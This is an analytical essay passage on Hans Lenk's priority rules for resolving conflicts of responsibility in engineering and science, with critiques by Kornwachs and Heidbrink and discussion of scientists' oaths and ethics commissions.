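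The rules do give the planners a list of things to find out, such as whether anyone's health is at stake and whether the damage would be permanent. Under Rule 14, they should also look for a compromise, perhaps a smaller dam combined with repairs to leaking pipes. *Technology Development as a Normative Practice*, a paper with damming as its case study, finds that engineering ethics still lacks a concrete rationale for ranking values in practice. Lenk and Maring's rules are an attempt to supply one, but two competent planners could apply them to this valley and disagree.

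### Where the last rule belongs

Rule 15, the last on the list, puts concrete humanity ahead of formal universal principles, and some of the rules above it look like such principles. This is puzzling, because if the rules are in order of priority, the last one should be the weakest.

One solution is to treat concrete humanity as a tie-breaker, used only after the other fourteen rules have failed to decide. This fits the rule's position and Lenk's Latin maxim, which applies "when in doubt". But it does not fit the rule's wording, which puts concrete humanity before formal principles, because a tie-breaker applies only after all the principles have been applied.

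Alternatively, rule 15 may be an override that defeats any abstract rule that would lead to inhumane treatment. Its wording supports this reading, as does Lenk's later motto, *Humanitas concreta praestet* ("concrete humanity has priority"). But an override could defeat too many rules. An inspector might find a dangerous fault in a factory just before Christmas. If she closes the factory, two hundred families whom she knows will lose their wages. If she lets it run, someone may die, but nobody can say who. With an override, she would be tempted to keep the factory open because the families are concrete and the safety regulation is abstract, even though the regulation exists to protect people just as real as the ones she knows. An override would also be hard to reconcile with the absolute priority of basic rights in rule 1.

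The rule could also guide how people apply the other fourteen. They would then have to consider those affected when deciding what counts as harm, urgency or a fair compromise. The inspector would have to think about the workers the fault might kill as well as the families, and might close the factory while pressing the firm to keep paying wages.

The seventeen-rule version offers some evidence for this reading. Under its rule 8, direct responsibility usually comes before indirect responsibility, but the importance and long-range effects of the consequences can change this. The rule then refers readers to rule 17, on concrete humanity. A tie-breaker would not be needed until rule 8 had been applied, so the cross-reference fits a guide better. It would also fit an override, however, and Lenk and Maring dropped it in 2002, so it is weak evidence on its own. The guide reading is still the best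 of the three, because it also leaves rule 1 intact and explains why concrete humanity can stand last without being least important. But if rule 15 guides the use of the other rules, it does not itself rank one responsibility above another, and "priority rule" is a misleading name for it.

### What the losing side is still owed

An obligation still holds when another outranks it. *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, teaching material from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which someone ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. Engineers are prone to moral overload, which means having more obligations than they can meet, because people expect them to deliver safety, sustainability, jobs and privacy all at once. The Dutch philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel have written about this problem in engineering.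 *What Do We Have to Lose?* connects moral overload with "moral residue", the distress people may feel after a choice because a duty remains unfulfilled.

Suppose the town gets its dam. Rule 14 may justify the decision, but the farmers have still lost their land. If an official told them that human and social compatibility ranked higher, that would explain why they lost it but not compensate them.

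Lenk and Maring can reply that their rules hold only prima facie, and that they claim only that the rules help to solve conflicts, "or at least" to sort them out and trace their sources. The first half of this reply is stronger than it may look. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, who introduced the idea of prima facie duties in 1930, held that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the other person. An overridden duty can thus still leave a smaller duty to fulfill. Lenk and Maring's theory allows for such remaining duties, but their list of rules hardly mentions them. Rule 5 comes closest, because it requires a fair distribution of burdens, but it applies only when a conflict has no practical solution. They could easily add a rule about compensating the losing side.

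A ranking may also encourage people to accept a conflict as they find it. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that an inventive solution can sometimes satisfy both obligations, and that many dilemmas result from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets. In the Challenger case, for example, Lund might never have had to choose between the crew and the schedule if someone had acted on the engineers' warnings in the years before.

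Lenk and Maring address prevention separately from the rules. They suggest that firms appoint an official devil's advocate to speak for dissenting opinions, consult outside experts and set up an office of internal control. They also want legal support for employees pressured because of their ethical standards. These measures might have helped an engineer in Boisjoly's position more than a sixteenth rule would have.

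### Rankings that people set

Lenk and Maring took rules from a book on business ethics and a technical standard and added others that seemed right to them. They do not derive their order from any deeper principle. Kornwachs thinks nobody can do much better, because people have to set priorities between values and cannot derive them from principles. In his view, people of different cultures and professions largely agree about which values matter but disagree about their order. A journalist and a politician both believe in truth, but they rank it differently when it conflicts with something else.

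He illustrates this with guidelines on evaluating technology from the VDI, the German association of engineers. They list eight values, including safety, health, ecological quality and economic welfare. The values are deliberately unranked, so that the people assessing a technology have to discuss the order and make it public. Kornwachs likewise expects each engineer to decide how to weigh safety against economy. Lenk's rule 11 seems to rule out such weighing by putting safety first. But Lenk and Maring accept that precautions should have a reasonable cost, so engineers who follow the rule still have to decide what cost is reasonable.

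For severe conflicts, Kornwachs still relies on "meta-rules" borrowed from Lenk and Werhane, which correspond to three of the fifteen rules. Moral responsibility comes before role responsibility, individual rights come before utility, and public welfare comes before particular interests. He applies the last only to interests that "are not of moral nature". Without that limit, rule 10 could seem to let public welfare override an individual's moral claims, and only rule 1 would prevent it. Lenk included the same limit in his list from the 2020s.

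Kornwachs's own principle is that people should act so as to preserve the conditions under which everyone involved can behave responsibly. These conditions include real options, a free choice between them, and clarity about what each person is responsible for. It follows that nobody should force another person into a dilemma in which every option is morally unacceptable. An engineer who cannot reconcile her values with her employer's should be able to leave without ruining her career, and organisations should make it possible to act well without heroism. BART met neither requirement, and some of its managers even hindered a dismissed engineer's job search by calling him a troublemaker.

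Kornwachs stresses that moral systems differ, but his principle is itself a fixed priority. He asks people to understand each other's values, but he could not treat a system that denied some of them a free choice as just another ranking, because it would violate his principle. He and Lenk are therefore closer than they first appear, and their proposals suit different moments. Kornwachs's principle gives Morton Thiokol and NASA good reason to protect engineers who object, long before any launch. On the evening of the decision, Lund had to say yes or no, and rule 7 would have been more useful to him.

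## How have reviewers and later writers received the book?

No review of Lenk's lectures seems to be available online, so it is unknown how their first readers judged them. A search may turn up Hornig's *Schlette, Heinz Robert, Konkrete Humanität* (1993), but that reviews a different book, which Heinz Robert Schlette published under the same main title in 1991.

Other writers have used Lenk's work, but the clearest examples concern ideas he had published before 1998. Kornwachs borrowed meta-rules from Lenk and Werhane, and Lenk and Maring had been publishing such rules for years. The German philosopher Ludger Heidbrink cites *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* (1992) for Lenk's six-place analysis of responsibility. These examples are evidence of Lenk's influence on the subject, but they offer little evidence of the influence of the lectures themselves.

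Schoolbooks have also used Lenk's work. A bibliography of his writings in *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (Mieg, Lenk and Parthey 2020), a yearbook on responsibility in science, lists many short texts in German textbooks. An ethics textbook for Baden-Württemberg, published in 2010 and 2011, has pieces by him on the Pinto, the Challenger disaster, co-responsibility and the individual's responsibility in a group, most of them a page or two long. The editors evidently thought that pupils could work with his distinctions. Other textbooks had printed short texts of his on responsibility in 1996 and 1997, so this use too began before the lectures came out.

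According to Lenk, two institutions that might have used his distinctions did not. In 2014 the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, issued recommendations on research that others could misuse. Lenk approved of much in them, including their concern for whistleblowers. But he complained that they twice mentioned a "special responsibility" of scientists without explaining it, offered no rules for conflicts and ignored the existing analyses. He was not a neutral judge, since those analyses included his own. If his description is right, researchers would have learned from the recommendations that publishing a result and preventing its misuse both matter, but not which should take priority when the two conflict.

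The angriest response Lenk reports came long before the lectures, after he wrote in the Karlsruhe university magazine in 1984 that no individual could really bear the responsibility for a major technical project any more. He asked what good it would do if the manager of a nuclear power station resigned after a "maximum credible accident". A physicist at the nuclear research centre in Jülich wrote to accuse him of distorting the facts. The physicist explained that engineers used the term for an accident that the plant was designed to control, and that the law already made technicians answerable for this. He suggested that Lenk write about the responsibility of academic teachers instead.

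The physicist was right about the term. But the Chernobyl disaster two years later went far beyond what the plant could control, and dismissing the plant's head did not help the people harmed. Lenk says he gladly took the advice to deal with practice, and held seminars with colleagues from the engineering departments.

### Heidbrink's objection to too much responsibility

Heidbrink thinks that people use the word "responsibility" far too freely. He found it more than 125 times in the 72 pages of the German Christian Democrats' 1993 programme, and the carmaker Opel advertised "responsibility with pleasure" in the same decade. He thinks people appeal to responsibility when they no longer know which rules apply or who caused the harm, so he does not see the word's popularity as a sign of moral progress. Modern economies and technologies have effects that nobody intended, and holding someone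 responsible for them can hide how little influence anyone had.

He also calls the concept a parasite because it depends on norms that it cannot supply. A court can hold an engineer responsible only if there is a law or value to judge her by. He argues that adding more types and criteria of responsibility soon creates more confusion than clarity, unless theorists first ask whether the concept is useful in complex situations. He does not single Lenk out, but he has just cited Lenk's six places as one version of the standard theory, so the criticism covers Lenk too.

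Lenk can accept most of the point about norms, because the standard is one of his six places and he says that action responsibility needs norms to give it content. The objection is stronger against his claim that power and knowledge create responsibility, because they do so only for someone who already accepts a norm such as Jonas's, that the powerful should look after what depends on them.

The six places are also a good remedy for the inflation that Heidbrink describes. If a party programme says that citizens must take more responsibility, a reader can ask for what, towards whom and by what standard. Suppose it means that unemployed people are responsible to the state for finding work. Lenk holds people responsible only if they could have intervened, so the reader can then ask whether there are jobs they could do. Heidbrink likewise warns that talk of personal responsibility can shift burdens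 onto weaker people, and he lists what they need before they can take on that responsibility, including health, education and a basic income.

Heidbrink and Lenk also agree more than one might expect about organisations. Heidbrink says that systems operate responsibly when they "personalise" their decisions, which presumably means that someone identifiable must answer for them. Lenk likewise refuses to accept "the system did it" as an excuse.

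Heidbrink and Lenk disagree about how far responsibility reaches. Heidbrink treats it as a scarce good and would limit it to areas where responsible action can have an effect. He thinks it absurd to trace climate change to individual polluters or to place the whole of creation under moral protection. Lenk agrees that nobody can be responsible for everything, but he extends duties to ecosystems and holds people co-responsible for harm they cause together. Heidbrink's criticism stands on this point, because Lenk has no finished method for working out each person's share. A commuter who hears that she is co-responsible for the climate still does not know how much she has to answer for, or whether selling her car would be enough.

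### From Schweitzer to Mengzi

Lenk has done a great deal to spread the principle himself, and he started before the lectures appeared in 1998. The bibliography in the yearbook lists a 1995 article on concrete humanity in a newsletter for supporters of Schweitzer's hospital. At least seven more articles with the phrase in their titles followed in 1996 and 1997, one of them in Italian.

Lenk later published on concrete humanity outside Germany, in Russian in 2011 and in Chinese in 2012, and his 2019 article on responsibility for nature appeared in a Polish journal. The Chinese article compared Schweitzer with Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC. The comparison makes sense, because Mengzi's best-known example is the alarm anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. If two thinkers so far apart arrived at something like concrete humanity, it is less likely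 to be just a product of Schweitzer's Protestant upbringing. These publications show that editors abroad were interested in the idea, but not whether their readers accepted it.

### Fifteen theses on responsibility in science

Lenk's most detailed later use of the principle concerns the responsibility of scientists. He drafted a series of theses on the subject between 1996 and 1998. He later revised fifteen of them, drawing on a 2015 colloquium in Karlsruhe, and republished them in the 2020s, though their substance dates from about the same time as the lectures.

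He was writing against a view that many eminent scientists held. The physicist and Nobel laureate Rudolf Mössbauer said in 1994 that people in basic research have no responsibility at all. In 1970 the biochemist Ernst Chain had defended this view by arguing that scientists cannot know at the start of a project what they will find, so nobody can blame them for what others do with it. Chain thought that even scientists who develop weapons are not responsible for the destruction the weapons cause.

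Lenk's second thesis takes a middle position, that complete neutrality is as unrealistic as making the scientist solely responsible. For example, he does not blame Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, for the atomic bomb that others built with it, but he does give Edward Teller a share of the blame for the hydrogen bomb. Chain's argument holds for Hahn, who could not have foreseen the bomb when he began his experiments, but not for Teller, who set out to build a bomb and knew what it was for.

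Most scientists are somewhere between Hahn and Teller. Lenk's fourth thesis is that in fields such as genetic engineering, a result can be applied almost at once, so "I only do basic research" is a weaker excuse than it used to be. He also cites the philosopher Andrew Belsey, who accepted that scientists cannot predict their results but thought they could often tell which lines of research might end in disaster. The physicist Werner Buckel, a colleague of Lenk's, remarked that scientists are happy to take responsibility for the good consequences of their work and that disowning the bad ones is dishonest. This is a fair reply to scientists who have accepted prizes for useful discoveries, but a scientist could consistently decline both the credit and the blame.

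The philosopher Hermann Lübbe objected that scientists cannot assess every harmful side effect of progress, and that such decisions belong to politics. Lenk agrees that scientists cannot bear the whole burden. But a toxicologist may still know that one compound is dangerous even if she cannot foresee everything, and under Lenk's first thesis that knowledge makes her co-responsible.

In the yearbook he co-edited, Harald Mieg instead emphasises that science has become a profession that sets and enforces its own standards. West Germany had about 5,500 full-time professors in 1950 and about 34,000 in 1995, and being one requires qualifications rather than heroism. Lenk admires the eighteen scientists, including Hahn, who publicly opposed nuclear weapons for West Germany in 1957, because they recognised the co-responsibility that came with their knowledge. Mieg connects such protests with a time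 when scientists saw themselves as an elite, and notes that today an institution, the UN's climate panel, brings climate research to the public.

Lenk and Mieg differ partly in emphasis, since Lenk also wants hearings, ethics committees for particular tasks and protection for whistleblowers, while Mieg thinks scientists still have responsibilities as citizens. But Mieg admits the profession regulates itself less well in industrial laboratories than in universities. A chemist whose firm wants to keep a bad test result quiet may have no professional body to rely on, and then much depends on her own conscience.

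Lenk's ninth thesis concerns people in her position. When responsibilities conflict, he says, the individual's own humane decision should be decisive, though it cannot be the only foundation. He describes conscience as consciously ascribing responsibility to oneself. It follows, in his tenth thesis, that learning to tell the kinds of responsibility apart also trains one's conscience. The fourteenth thesis makes concrete humanity a central guiding principle, with the Latin maxim for cases of doubt.

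The maxim is most useful in experiments on people. Under it, a doctor who suspects that a new drug is harming a volunteer should protect the volunteer, even if that delays the trial. A physicist studying an unknown particle has no such person to consider, because nobody yet knows whom the work will affect, or how. Lenk has to rely in her case on the more general duty to look out for dangers and report them.

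### Why not an oath or a commission?

Some scientists and philosophers have hoped to settle these matters with an oath like medicine's Hippocratic oath. Karl Popper wanted science students to take one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, published a version in 1999. People who take it promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment.

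Lenk likes the idea of an oath but expects little from it. It is hard to check or enforce, and so general that almost anyone could swear it. Few weapons designers, for example, would say they intend harm, since most believe they are deterring a war. An oath also does not remove the career incentives to ignore ethics. Lenk cites a study of American medical researchers by the sociologist Bernard Barber, who found that ambitious but less successful scientists were especially likely to push ethical concerns aside in experiments on people.

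Lenk's own maxim is just as easy to agree to, but he also wants scientists to discuss case studies and scientific associations to draft and test priority rules in public.

Lenk is equally doubtful about a permanent ethics commission for the whole of science, which O. P. Obermeier had proposed in 1979. Such a body would have to predict discoveries and their consequences, and he says the super-experts it would need do not exist. Its members would be as overwhelmed as the individual scientist. But he supports committees that review experiments on people, because researchers can say in advance in those cases who will be at risk and from what.

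This is a good argument against a single commission for everything, but it does not rule out committees for dangerous fields. If Belsey is right that a virologist can often tell when an experiment might end in disaster, then a committee of virologists can too, and it has less to gain from going ahead. Lenk's reason for accepting committees in medicine would support one here, provided the researchers can describe the danger before they start.
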